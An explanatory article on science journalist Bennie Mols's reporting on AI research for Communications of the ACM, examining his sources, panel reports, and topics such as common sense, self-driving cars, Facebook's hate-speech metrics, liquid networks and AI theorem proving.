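# Bennie Mols's reporting on AI research for Communications of the ACM

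## Who is Bennie Mols, and what does he write for Communications of the ACM?

Bennie Mols is a Dutch freelance science journalist who lives in Amsterdam and specialises in artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. He has written since at least 2019 for *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists. Most of his articles for the magazine are based on a single interview or conference session.

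Mols has degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in physics. While working on the doctorate, he noticed that he was more of a generalist than a specialist, he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation in its profile *Bennie Mols*. He started with articles, went on to radio, and began writing about AI in 2010, when it was still mainly basic science. The 2024 profile credits him with more than 700 popular science articles and 13 books. An older note on his blog, where he calls himself "an allrounder", lists 400 articles and eight books.

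Several of Mols's books are about intelligent machines. *Turings tango* and the later *Slim, slimmer, slimst* ("Smart, smarter, smartest", 2023) deal with AI. *Hallo Robot*, written with Nieske Vergunst, came out in Dutch in 2017 and in English a year later. Announcing the translation, Mols (2018) wrote that robots might drive people around, teach children and keep elderly parents company, but also mentioned the fear that they will take half of all jobs. The European Science-Media Hub's *Bennie Mols* also lists a Chinese edition and a TEDx talk, "The one thing computers and robots will never be able to do". Mols has many clients besides the ACM. Journa's *Bennie Mols*, a portfolio page, also names the newspaper NRC, the engineering magazine *De Ingenieur* and the popular science magazine *KIJK*.

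### The magazine

CACM prints research articles, opinion columns and journalism. In its July 2026 issue, Communications of the ACM (2026) describes its reader as "today's computing professional". ACM members get the magazine with their yearly dues, which are $99, or $42 for students, and anyone else pays $269. In the same issue, editor-in-chief James Larus writes that ACM membership has not grown during three decades of explosive growth in computing, and that it remains centred on the traditional academic disciplines. Mols is therefore writing largely for people who know computing well, but a specialist in databases may know little about robots, so he explains basic points. In one article, for example, he writes that the text generator GPT-3 takes a piece of text and produces the most likely continuation.

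Mols's articles appear partly in print and partly in ACM News, the online news section. On his blog, he says that eleven of them appeared in ACM News and seven in *Communications* itself, and he says only that the other two are on the ACM's website. Other journalists also cover AI for the magazine. The July 2026 issue has news articles on AI in physics and on AI in universities, by Allyn Jackson and Esther Shein, and nothing by Mols.

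### The articles

Mols's blog lists 20 ACM articles, from June 2019 to December 2025, when he posted *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*. The table uses the blog's dates, some of which are the dates of the blog posts.

| Date | Article | Main source or event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | How Computation is Changing Journalism | Nicholas Diakopoulos, Northwestern University |
| May 2020 | Building a human-AI dream team | Daniel Weld, University of Washington |
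| June 2020 | Giving AI common sense | Yejin Choi, Allen Institute for AI |
| July 2020 | The Impact of AI on Organizations | Marleen Huysman, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam |
| August 2020 | Self-driving vehicles start understanding pedestrians and cyclists | Dariu Gavrila, TU Delft |
| December 2020 | Breakthrough in energy efficient artificial intelligence | Sander Bohté, CWI |
| July 2021 | Engineering Additional Creativity | Melissa Roemmele, AI researcher |
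| July 2021 | Using AI to Drill Down in Physics | Jesse Thaler, MIT |
| October 2021 | The Outlook for Virtual Meetups | Pablo Cesar, CWI |
| October 2021 | Can future discoveries be made by artificial intelligence? | Panel, Heidelberg |
| October 2022 | There is Plenty of Room at The Top (of Supercomputing) | Jack Dongarra, University of Tennessee |
| October 2022 | Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through | Panel, Heidelberg |
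| November 2022 | Small Sensors for Big Challenges | Shwetak Patel, University of Washington |
| May 2023 | 'Let a Thousand AIs Bloom' | David Danks, University of California, San Diego |
| April 2025 | AI Risks for Democracy, the Economy, and Civil Rights | Conference session, Boston |
| April 2025 | How Liquid Networks Make Robots Smarter | Daniela Rus, MIT |
| May 2025 | Rethinking Social Media's Future | Sarita Schoenebeck, University of Michigan |
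| May 2025 | AI in the Era of Climate Change | Conference session, Boston |
| December 2025 | Let a Digital Twin Predict Your Heart's Health | Amanda Randles, Duke University |
| December 2025 | The path to a superhuman AI mathematician | Sanjeev Arora, Princeton University |

Twenty is a minimum, because Mols calls the blog a selection of his work. It has no ACM article between May 2023 and April 2025, when his other work included a book, articles for NRC and pieces for two Dutch universities. He also told the Heidelberg foundation that he had interviewed the computing pioneers Vint Cerf, Fred Brooks, Edward Feigenbaum and Leslie Valiant, none of whom appears in the list. Those interviews may have been for other clients, or for ACM articles that he never posted.

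Fifteen of the 20 articles are about AI. Three cover its use in science and mathematics (Thaler, Arora and the 2021 panel), and three cover how people work alongside it (Diakopoulos, Weld and Huysman). Four cover research on vehicles (Gavrila), robots (Rus), common sense (Choi) and writing (Roemmele). Two are about energy, one is about risks to society, and two are about the state of deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Deep learning has dominated AI since about 2012.

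The other five work in computing more broadly. Dongarra, who won the 2021 Turing Award for numerical software that let scientific programs keep up with four decades of faster hardware, talked to Mols about the future of supercomputers. Patel builds sensing systems for health and sustainability, and said that after reaching a million people he was now "going to go for a billion". Cesar showed Mols two virtual-reality rooms in Amsterdam where cameras capture people in three dimensions, so that distant friends might one day meet as live 3D models. Randles is developing virtual replicas of a patient's blood vessels, using some data from wearable devices, to predict heart attacks before symptoms appear. Schoenebeck considers the harms of social media urgent and growing, and the article about her subject discusses decentralised networks and open protocols as possible solutions.

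### Interviews, panels and lectures

Each of Mols's question-and-answer interviews features one researcher. His 2019 conversation with Diakopoulos, who helped found the study of computational journalism, is typical. Mols asks what all journalists should know about Diakopoulos's new book. Diakopoulos answers that journalists' mental work is very hard to automate completely, though parts of it will be automated, and that jobs in journalism will change but not disappear. He is making a forecast about other people's livelihoods that his own book argues for. Only the interviewer can object in this format, and Mols tends to ask his subjects to elaborate instead. He opens his 2023 interview with Danks by asking what led Danks to his conclusion, then prompts him with "Such as…" and asks whether he can give an example.

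An article's only source may hold a minority view. Danks criticizes the field's concentration on deep learning, so printing his views unopposed made the series somewhat more balanced, but it left the article one-sided for anyone who reads only that one.

Panel reports differ from Mols's other articles because the speakers answer each other. For the ACM, he covered a 2021 discussion of AI in scientific discovery, with the sociologist Harry Collins and Jeffrey Dean of Google among the speakers, and a 2022 discussion of deep learning with eight panellists. The clearest example is a report outside the ACM list, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence*, on a panel that Mols moderated in September 2024. (A reader's comment names him as the report's author.) The psychologist Celeste Kidd said that people know what they do not know and signal it to one another, and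 she called current AI models' difficulty with this a major limitation. Eric Schulz, who runs an institute for human-centred AI in Munich, replied that every statement of what AI cannot do needs an asterisk and the word "yet". He had given language models psychological tests, and the results had repeatedly surprised him. The newest models did almost as well as people at judging whether a tower of blocks would fall over.

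They also disagreed about curiosity. Kidd knew of no model that was good at inventing games people would enjoy. Schulz thought that researchers can test for curiosity once they define it formally, and that models then often show some forms of it. An interview with only one of them would not have shown readers this disagreement.

Still, a panel's balance depends on its guests, whom the organisers choose. Mols also adds comments of his own. After the neuropsychologist Brigitte Röder explained how the slow human brain makes up for its limits by forming general rules, he wrote that abstraction and generalisation "are still huge challenges for AI", a claim Schulz might have wanted to qualify.

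Mols's lecture reports give readers the least protection against one-sided claims, because the lecturer chooses both the questions and the answers. In September 2025, Mols heard Arora explain how AI might come to prove more theorems than human mathematicians have, and his article follows the talk, including its forecasts. Mols sometimes interviews the speaker afterwards. Duke University's *Let a Digital Twin Predict Your Heart's Health* describes his article on Randles as based on an interview about her lecture. An interview lets him ask for clarification, but it doesn't provide a second opinion.

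### Where he finds his sources

At least six of the 20 articles come from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual week-long event in Germany where, according to the forum, 200 selected young researchers meet winners of the top prizes in mathematics and computing. Mols values the chance to interview laureates there in person, and told the forum's foundation that "nothing beats conferences where people meet face to face". Two more articles come from sessions at the February 2025 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Boston.

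Each of the six Heidelberg articles features at least one winner of an ACM prize. Dongarra has won the Turing Award, as have Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Raj Reddy from the 2022 panel. Arora, Patel, Randles and Dean have won the ACM Prize in Computing. ACM's *Laureates of Computer Science and Mathematics Meet the Next Generation* also mentions an ACM committee for selecting young researchers, so the ACM's magazine is reporting on the ACM's own laureates at a meeting whose attendees the ACM helps choose. The laureates are worth hearing, but a journalist who relies on them will meet fewer researchers whose ideas have not been widely accepted.

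Judging by the rest of the list, Mols seems to prefer interviewing people in person. Choi and Weld both work in Seattle, and their interviews appeared within about a week of each other. He interviewed Rus in her office at MIT, near the Boston conference. That article and the two conference reports came out between 1 April and 12 May 2025, so all three probably came from one trip. He interviewed Thaler over Zoom, but that was in 2021, during the pandemic.

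Mols gives only four researchers in Europe an article of their own, and all four work in the Netherlands. Bohté, who makes AI that needs far less energy, and Cesar both work at CWI, the national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. Gavrila leads a group on intelligent vehicles in Delft, and Huysman studies in Amsterdam how AI affects organisations. At least eleven of the other researchers who get their own article, or who open one, work in the United States. No British, French or German laboratory gets such an article, and Europeans from outside the Netherlands appear through the panels, as Collins of Cardiff did, so an ACM reader could easily mistake Dutch research for European research.

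He has also written for Dutch universities. In November 2024 TU Delft's *Pioneering Tech* published his article on a robotic microscope for surgeons, and LAB42, a hub at the University of Amsterdam, published one on AI in healthcare. Science journalists often combine such work with independent reporting. Because the Netherlands is small, he sometimes covers institutions he also writes for.

### What he thinks himself

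Mols rarely argues for his own views in his ACM articles, but he has stated them elsewhere. In a podcast, *The story of Artificial Intelligence with Bennie Mols*, he summed up his position as "digital humanism" (Mols, 2021). He thinks people should become more digitally literate and have equal opportunities to use technology, and that technology should become more human. His position also includes "hybrid intelligence", the idea that the future belongs to those who work best together with AI. In a Dutch column, he expresses the same thought as a test of whether people flourish more with computers and robots than without them.

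Mols is wary of forecasts that machines will replace professionals. The LAB42 article opens with a 2016 prediction by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Mols observes that by 2024 no radiologist had become obsolete and there was a shortage of them. He blames the failed prediction on Hinton's lack of medical knowledge. Yet in his report on that autumn's Heidelberg panel, he wrote that AI was on the verge of matching top radiologists in diagnosis. The two statements leave rather different impressions, but they are compatible, since a system can do well on test images long before hospitals can rely on it.

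His fullest statement is an October 2025 essay for the Dutch platform Beste-ID, *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the parrot began to think"). The title refers to the "stochastic parrot", a metaphor for the view that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, merely repeats patterns in its training text. Mols rejects this view. He argues that training a model to predict words has produced abilities that nobody explicitly put in, including arithmetic, reasoning and programming. He cites models from Google and OpenAI that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. This is good evidence against the parrot view, because reciting old text does not solve new problems of that difficulty. It is less useful for judging how far to trust a chatbot's everyday answers, and for those Mols sets a lower standard. He says users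 should treat the models as creative sparring partners rather than fact machines, since correcting an imperfect answer is often quicker than finding a perfect one.

Mols acknowledges that the models have, "for the time being at least", hardly any grasp of the physical world, no internal model of how it works, and limited ability to plan and reason about causes. He also accepts critics' points about energy use and partly illegally obtained training material, but gives them only half a sentence. He concludes that the benefits will far outweigh the drawbacks, and his only support for this prediction is that the same was true of the computer and the internet.

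The people Mols chooses for his ACM articles also reflect some of this outlook. Diakopoulos expects journalists and AI to merge their work, Roemmele wants text generators to augment human writers, and Weld designs teams of people and machines. All three speak for themselves, but their ideas come close to what Mols calls hybrid intelligence.

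## What do his articles say AI systems can and cannot do?

Mols's articles from 2020 and 2021 mostly start with something AI did badly at the time. For *Giving AI common sense* (2020), Mols visited Yejin Choi in Seattle, where she led Mosaic, a project to teach machines common-sense knowledge and reasoning. He called this one of the hardest and oldest challenges in the field. Mosaic had started in 2018 and just produced its first results.

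Common sense here means everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as the fact that water spills when a glass tips over. Some researchers had spent decades writing such knowledge down as logical rules. Choi objected, in another article in Communications of the ACM, that outsiders find such rules hard to interpret or extend, and she paid crowd workers to supply the knowledge in ordinary language instead. Neural networks on their own did no better than the logical rules. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), the AI critic Gary Marcus tested a language model and mocked its answers on Twitter shortly before Choi was due to present COMET, which used a similar model for common-sense reasoning.

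AI's lack of common sense lasted longer than most of its problems. In July 2024, Strogatz (2024) introduced Choi on the podcast *The Joy of Why* by calling this lack a telltale sign that a language model's intelligence is artificial. That is harder to say of late-2026 models, which can do a day's worth of software work with little help. But nobody has a complete list of what common sense includes, so it is also hard to say when a machine has it.

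Daniel Weld's approach was to design AI systems on the assumption that they will make mistakes. Mols introduces the subject with autocorrect, which usually works but is sometimes bizarrely wrong, and Tesla's autopilot, where errors are much more serious. Weld and colleagues at Microsoft had proposed 18 guidelines for software that contains AI. Microsoft's *Human-AI interaction* groups them by when they apply: at first, during regular use, when the system is wrong, and over time. Planning for errors remains sensible however rare they become. Mols interviewed only Weld, which blurs the credit a little, since Microsoft names Saleema Amershi as the lead researcher.

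How hard it is for a car to drive itself depends on the city. *Self-driving vehicles start understanding pedestrians and cyclists* (Mols, 2020) compares Phoenix, where companies were running many of their large tests, with Amsterdam, where the roads are narrow, it often rains, and cyclists come close to the cars and don't always obey the rules. A car in Amsterdam has to predict what a woman with a child on the back of her bike is planning to do.

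Dariu Gavrila's group in Delft works on such guesses. According to RoboValley's *Self driving cars begin to understand road users behaviour*, pedestrian detection in 2003 found only 40% of pedestrians and falsely detected up to ten a minute, often in trees and traffic lights. By 2010, it found 90% with no false detections. Predicting what a pedestrian will do next is harder. In 2019, the group demonstrated a car that could tell from the posture of someone suddenly crossing the road whether that person had noticed it, and that swerved if not. Gavrila cautioned that this was only one situation and that he did not know how well it would scale to a busy city centre, so Mols's headline is about right to describe the work as a beginning.

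Gavrila expected robotaxis to take at least another 20 years to reach several parts of a city like Amsterdam, but added with a laugh that people give that figure when they have no idea. In a later article on TU Delft's news site Delta, *Researchers are developing a self-driving vehicle in the Robotics Lab*, he says that driverless cars no longer surprise anyone in the United States and China, and that Europe is behind. Mols's contrast between Phoenix and Amsterdam has held up well. According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), Delft was still working on how cars can better understand people.

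Mols (2021) considered OpenAI's GPT-3 one of the biggest AI breakthroughs of 2020. He was impressed that it could learn tasks, including "simple arithmetic problems", from a few examples. But he also reported that it needed a lot of human intervention to produce anything interesting. Melissa Roemmele saw this as an advantage because she wants text generators to assist writers.

RWS's *Using Linguistic AI for Idea Elaboration in Creative Writing* describes an experiment in which Roemmele trained a language model to expand a list of words into a full sentence. The model had a positive influence on people who did the same task themselves. This is some evidence that generated text can help a writer with a small exercise, but it doesn't show that the generator will always need the writer. GPT-3 needed human intervention, but later models need much less.

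### The 2022 panel on deep learning

*Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* is Mols's report on the Heidelberg panel of September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The panel discussed what deep learning could do and how it was affecting society. Mols found Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the most optimistic panelist. LeCun said that a few more years of work had disproved most of the many claims about what deep learning can't do.

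Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objected to the idea that technology moves forward by its own will while society adapts. She said that technology can take many paths and people choose among them, so they remain fully responsible for the systems they build. Mols took his headline from this answer. Vallor's objection would hold even if LeCun were right about all future capabilities, because it concerns who decides how to use them.

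The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *A Hot, Hot Topic Hits the Stage at #HLF22* (2022) reports LeCun's remark with the opposite meaning. In that version, he says people often claim that deep learning *can* do something, many of these claims turn out to be false, and one should be careful about making them. Mols's version, with "can't", is more plausible because more work can refute a claim that something is impossible, and because LeCun went on to say that deep learning had recently done things nobody imagined. A misheard "can't" would explain the difference, and the forum's video of the panel would show which version is correct.

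Mols reports the usual criticism that deep learning recognises patterns but is unsuitable for logic, whereas symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules, handles logic well. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio saw no reason why deep learning could not learn to reason, and Bengio pointed out that the human brain also uses some kind of neural network. This shows only that some neural network can reason, and Bengio accepted that the existing ones were not enough. He did not think scaling them up would be enough either, and wanted more inspiration from biology.

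Deep learning systems have since proved open conjectures in mathematics, so Bengio and LeCun were right that the method could reason. Bengio's doubt about scale is harder to judge. Besides making models larger, developers added other methods, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but this was hardly the turn to biology he had in mind.

Sanjeev Arora said that people cannot reason about deep networks, and that researchers need to understand more of what happens inside the "black box". Mols doesn't give the argument behind this remark, but the panel's moderator, Gorman, quotes it in *Hot Topic*. Developers train a network by adjusting it to lower a cost function, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Many different networks can reach the same low cost and still behave differently elsewhere, and the training algorithm tends to produce some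 of them rather than others, which theorists call its implicit bias. People therefore can't tell what a network is doing just from knowing what its developers trained it to do. Most of the magazine's readers could have followed this argument and learned from it why deep networks are hard to understand.

Mols also left out the research of Been Kim of Google Brain, who works on this problem. He quotes only her advice to ask whether machine learning is the right tool, because a solution without AI may sometimes be better. Gorman quotes her comparing explanation to translation. Kim said that Korean and English concepts never align perfectly but align well enough to convey the gist, and she wants a language that does the same for people and machines. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's report adds her example of a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled human experts. Her advice is useful,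 but readers of Mols's article would not learn that anyone on the panel had a plan for making AI systems understandable.

His selection was better on Africa. Dina Machuve, a data scientist, built systems that detect poultry and crop diseases early. She chose to work with images because Africa has around 2,000 languages, often with little data in them. Mols writes that AI technologies exist for none of these languages, a stronger claim than either of the other accounts makes, and one that was false for at least Swahili. Only he reports that, according to Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind, people in Africa presented no papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2006 and 2016.

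Another panellist, Raj Reddy, who had worked in AI since the 1960s, said that within ten years even an illiterate person would be able to read any book and talk to anyone in their own language. Mols presents this as a forecast, but in Gorman's longer quotation Reddy introduces it as "the slogan I use".

Mols's biggest omission is what Bengio and LeCun said about AI's political and social effects. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, Bengio warned that people could use powerful AI to damage democracy and personal security, and doubted that political organisations could deal with it. LeCun said that sociologists and ethicists should help make AI's effects fair. In Mols's account, the two deep learning pioneers talk almost entirely about capability and leave the social questions to others, so the panel looks more divided between engineers and critics than it was.

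### Does Facebook detect 96% of hate speech?

LeCun's example of progress was that Facebook automatically detected 96% of all hate speech, up from about 40% four years earlier. The words "of all" are wrong, but Mols is paraphrasing LeCun, so the error may be either man's.

The figure matches what Meta calls its proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this as the number of posts the company acted on before any user reported them, divided by the total number it acted on. The calculation excludes hate speech that nobody caught. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 100 of them, 96 found by its software and four after complaints. The proactive rate is 96%, although the software found only 9.6% of the hateful messages.

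A year before the panel, Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reported that the rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but warned that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company preferred to measure prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see is hate speech. LeCun was right that automatic detection had improved enormously, but the figure he cited doesn't measure how much hate speech still got through.

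The rate also fell to 90.2%, from 95.6%, in the quarter in which LeCun spoke, according to Meta's figures quoted in Geek News Central's *Meta releases community standards enforcement* (2022). Meta said that its software had become more accurate, for example at recognising jokes between friends, and so removed fewer posts by mistake. Total removals and other actions fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million. But the same figures imply that actions following user reports rose from about 600,000 to just over a million, so the software was probably also leaving more real hate speech for users to find.

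Meta published the fall a month after Mols's article, so he could not have known about it. He could have looked up the definition, though, and he had good reason to, because an employee was praising his own company's product.

LeCun also said that society would need even more automated filtering. But according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company now relies more on user reports for less severe violations, to make fewer mistakes and allow more speech.

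### Danks on what deep learning leaves out

For his next article on AI, Mols interviewed a much more sceptical source, David Danks, who teaches data science and philosophy in San Diego. They spoke at the AAAS meeting in Washington in March 2023. Danks argued that deep learning succeeds where researchers can measure what matters and define success. Trust and values meet neither condition, he said, because nobody knows how to express them as numbers. Yet he thought deep learning attracts so much effort that it "crowds everything else out", including work on problems it handles badly, such as symbolic reasoning, planning, and settling conflicts between parties with different values. Danks wanted funding agencies to support what companies neglect, and advised entrepreneurs to look for problems that deep learning would not solve.

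Danks had also given ChatGPT all his class assignments, and it "did very badly". It could summarise a topic at the level of Wikipedia but was poor at drawing inferences and constructing arguments. This was a fair test of the product he had, but the result was soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, nine days after the meeting ended. Mols's article came out on 4 May and did not mention GPT-4.

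At the meeting, Danks had spoken in a session with two computer scientists. His case is both stronger and more moderate in an account of the session published by its sponsor, the Computing Community Consortium, than in the interview. Danks showed that the share of AI papers mentioning neural networks had grown nearly sevenfold in four years. That supports his claim about their dominance, although a falling share for other methods doesn't prove that fewer people were working on them. He also said that a field that tries many approaches wastes more on ideas that fail, while a uniform one makes faster progress in the short term, a tradeoff missing from the interview. He proposed improving the technology underlying neural networks before funding more applications, whereas in the interview he says that as an entrepreneur he would "stay far away from deep learning".

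His fellow speakers gave examples. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described a student's network that judged accurately whether a photograph contained an animal. It had learned to look at the background, which photographers tend to blur behind animals. Another network recognised a school bus with complete certainty, but misidentified it with high confidence whenever the bus was in an odd position. Bo Li of the University of Illinois showed how small physical changes to a stop sign could make a car's vision system misread it. Mitchell said it is easy to get a program to learn, but hard to make it learn what you want. Larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but her explanation doesn't depend on size.

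Mols interviewed neither of them for the article. Hunter (2023) reports in *ACM Article Featuring CCC Council Member David Danks on AAAS Session* that Danks also sat on the sponsor's council and that the sponsor then promoted the interview on its blog. Mols does not mention the session or the council.

AI systems can now do several of the things Danks said they couldn't. Deep learning systems write long mathematical proofs, and AI agents plan and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day. Danks also said that self-driving cars can't reason their way out of unusual situations as human drivers can, but driverless cars have become ordinary in some American and Chinese cities. His advice to entrepreneurs looks poor in hindsight, at least for anyone who wanted to work on reasoning.

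The part about values has held up much better. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so mathematics and software meet both of his conditions, and progress there fits his argument. Even when a car drives perfectly well, someone still has to decide how much delay to accept for more safety. Danks offered a harder case. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in people of colour, should a developer make the software overstate those patients' risk so that biased doctors arrive at the right figure? More capable software might estimate the doctors' bias more accurately, but someone would still have to decide whether it should give a false figure to correct for that bias.

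### Liquid networks and the black box

Two years later, Mols returned to the black-box problem in *How liquid networks make robots smarter* (2025), which covers Daniela Rus's work on smaller networks at MIT. Researchers in her laboratory examined which parts of an image their self-driving car was using. The network used the whole scene, including bushes and trees beside the road, whereas human drivers mostly watch the horizon and the road's edges. This was much the same fault as in Mitchell's animal photographs. Rus wants to combine AI, which she describes as clever but confined to the digital world, with robots, which have bodies but mostly follow fixed programs. She calls the combination "physical AI".

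Her group's alternative is the liquid network. Ramin Hasani developed the idea in Vienna and then at MIT, with Rus among his advisers, and took inspiration from the nervous system of a tiny worm. In a liquid network, as Nautilus' *Researchers discover a more flexible approach to machine learning* explains, the neurons change how quickly they respond, depending on the input. Hasani and colleagues' paper "Liquid Time-constant Networks" (2020) expresses this in one equation. For a single neuron, it is:

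dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) · x + f · A

Here x is the neuron's state, dx/dt is how fast that state is changing, and τ and A are constants. The term f is the output of a small neural network that takes in the current input and state.

If f is zero, the state fades away, and the time constant τ sets how slowly. When an input makes f larger, the state moves towards a level set by A, and it moves faster because the effective time constant becomes τ / (1 + τf). If τ is one second, for example, the neuron responds on a scale of one second when f is 0 and a fifth of a second when f is 4. If f stayed at 4, the state would settle at 0.8 × A. The same neuron can therefore react slowly on an empty road and quickly at a bend. The neuron doesn't learn anything new during the drive, because the constants and the weights inside f stay fixed after training.

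Because each neuron does more, the network needs fewer of them. *Community Perspective*, an interview with Rus by Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds her, describes a liquid network of 19 neurons that steered a Lexus along a kilometre of private test road at 30 km/h. It did better than a conventional network with more than 100,000 neurons. In a separate test on data from 8,000 intensive-care patients, a liquid network predicted deaths with 87% accuracy after six seconds of training, compared with 85% for the best competing model after more than eight minutes.

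A small network is also easier to explain. Nineteen neurons have at most 342 connections from one to another, while 100,000 neurons could have about ten billion. Rus's team can convert the output of the 19-neuron model into a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow from the input to the steering command. An inspector could then check the rules before the car goes on the road. But the tree doesn't cover the ordinary image-processing layers that first reduce the camera picture to a few dozen features for the 19 neurons. If those layers mistake a shadow for the edge of the road, the steering decision will look sensible in the tree even though it is based on that error.

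The subheading of Mols's article makes a larger claim, that liquid networks "can learn to associate cause and effect". MIT's *These neural networks know what they’re doing* says the same, and Rus told Schmidt Sciences that her team can prove it under mathematical definitions of causality. Such a proof shows what the equations can represent, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular trained network has found the right causes. In one of the team's experiments, a drone was trained to fly to a target in the woods. The same model then worked in a city and with a moving target, which is good evidence that the network had learned to follow the target rather than the trees.

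Rus also has a commercial interest in the answer. She and her colleagues founded Liquid AI to build foundation models (large, general-purpose models) from liquid networks, and the company had raised about $38 million in seed funding by the time of that interview. Such models need far more than 19 neurons, and nobody could read a decision tree for one of them.

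## What has he reported about AI making scientific discoveries?

Mols has written three ACM articles about AI making scientific discoveries, two in 2021 and one in 2025. In *Using AI to Drill Down in Physics*, Mols (2021) interviewed Jesse Thaler of MIT, who directs an institute for AI and fundamental physics. The Standard Model, a very successful theory in particle physics, covers three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists are looking for places where it fails, which could lead them to new particles or forces, and Mols thought AI might play an important role in the search.

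Mols (2025) introduced the subject on his blog by asking whether a computer that can teach itself to beat the world champion at the board game Go could also discover new physics. The comparison leaves out that a Go program is given the rules and can compute who won each practice game, so it can learn from millions of them. Physicists are still looking for the rules, and testing a new theory may take a particle collider and years of work.

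Thaler wanted AI to do more than recognize patterns. In an article for CERN Courier, he argued that particle physicists must go beyond deep learning and design AI capable of "deep thinking". In a 2024 interview quoted on his website, he said off-the-shelf AI didn't yet work in a way physicists could use for discovery, but was close. In November 2026 he gave a talk in Boston called "Did Your Physics Discovery Really Need AI?", so the question was apparently still open in his field.

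### The 2021 panel

Mols began his report on the Heidelberg panel with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, and wrote that it was probably just the beginning. Jeff Dean of Google then described two kinds of problem that suit AI, one of which involves slow computer simulations, for example of molecules. Scientists can train a neural network on a simulation's results, and the network then gives approximate answers, sometimes 300,000 times as fast, which cuts a year-long calculation to less than two minutes.

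In Dean's other kind of problem, a program can propose solutions and a computer can score them. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to improve the next proposals. He said a machine could run 100,000 experiments this way in a weekend, while a person might manage a few hundred. But these experiments happen inside a computer, so their value depends on how accurate the scoring is, and a molecule that scores well as a drug may still not work in a patient.

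The sociologist Harry Collins, who had worked with gravitational-wave researchers for 45 years, described a messier process. People resigned, lost their jobs, got furious and refused to believe each other. In small meetings they gradually learned whom to trust, and Collins thought nobody could have made such an unlikely discovery without that trust. He called the best deep learning machines "essentially individualistic".

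Dean replied that people also find it hard to judge what is relevant and trustworthy. He pointed to a technique called "mixture of experts", in which a neural network learns to send each question to the specialised part that handles it best. This is a weak answer to Collins, because dividing up work within a network doesn't involve deciding whether to believe a colleague who says the detector has found something.

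Dafna Shahaf, a computer scientist in Jerusalem, works on analogies, such as the one that led NASA to hire origami experts to design folding spacecraft. Her program reads the description of an invention, extracts its purpose and mechanism, and looks for products that solve a similar problem in an unrelated field. She said people who used it became more creative. But she was most interested in how computers could develop a researcher's intuition for which questions are worth pursuing.

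The Computing Community Consortium wrote on its CCC Blog that human collaboration was the session's main theme. It reported Dean as saying that companies like his had made so many AI breakthroughs because they could bring together people with diverse expertise. The pandemic had moved the forum online, and Collins argued for face-to-face conferences. Mols includes neither remark, though he does say that all three speakers considered a variety of expertise important.

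### How an AI could train itself to do mathematics

Mathematicians need less of the trust that Collins described, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Sanjeev Arora's 2025 lecture was about what AI could do with such a checker. In *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*, Mols traces the idea to David Hilbert's early 20th-century dream of automating mathematics. Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that nobody can automate all of it, but the idea of a proof precise enough for a computer to check survived. Mathematicians can now write such proofs in the programming language Lean.

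Arora's path to a superhuman mathematician is a training loop. A model receives a theorem stated in Lean and writes many attempts at a proof. Lean accepts an attempt only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. The developers then train the model on the accepted proofs so that it can prove harder theorems in the next round. No person has to check the proofs, and eventually the model also writes the questions, so people no longer have to supply them. In *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, Skuse reports that Arora said there was increasing evidence that AI can generate very good questions.

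Arora's own group has built a system of this kind, Goedel-Prover. Its developers include Yejin Choi, whom Mols interviewed about common sense in 2020. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) explains how the system learns from failure. The model receives Lean's error messages and tries to repair its proof. If the proof still fails, the developers can turn its unfinished steps into smaller theorems for the model to practise on. Some of these may be false, so they also add the opposite of each one. Another language model writes easier versions of the problems Goedel-Prover can't solve and harder versions of those it can.

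The larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. With 32 attempts at each problem, it proved 88.1% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. That rose to 90.4% when it could correct itself twice. A DeepSeek model about 20 times its size proved 82.4% without self-correction. Goedel-Prover did much worse on university-level problems, solving 86 of the 644 in PutnamBench with up to 184 attempts at each.

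This is good evidence that the loop works, but people and other models still did a lot to start it. Goedel-Prover's first training proofs came from DeepSeek's models. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement means what the mathematician intended. If a translator drops "greater than 2" from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, the open problem becomes a false statement, which Lean can confirm is false because 2 is not such a sum. People who checked a sample of unsolved problems from older Lean data found mistranslations in over 80% of them. Lin and colleagues' new translator passed on 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for a competitor, but it still failed on about a quarter.

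In the abstract for his lecture, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora gives two reasons for scepticism. One is that human-made training data limits AI, which he answers with the loop. The other is that theorems such as Gödel's set a limit no machine can pass. He answers this by defining a superhuman AI mathematician, in words Mols quotes, as "one that can prove more theorems than humans have". Gödel's theorem rules out proving everything, but people haven't done that either, and an AI only has to prove more than they have.

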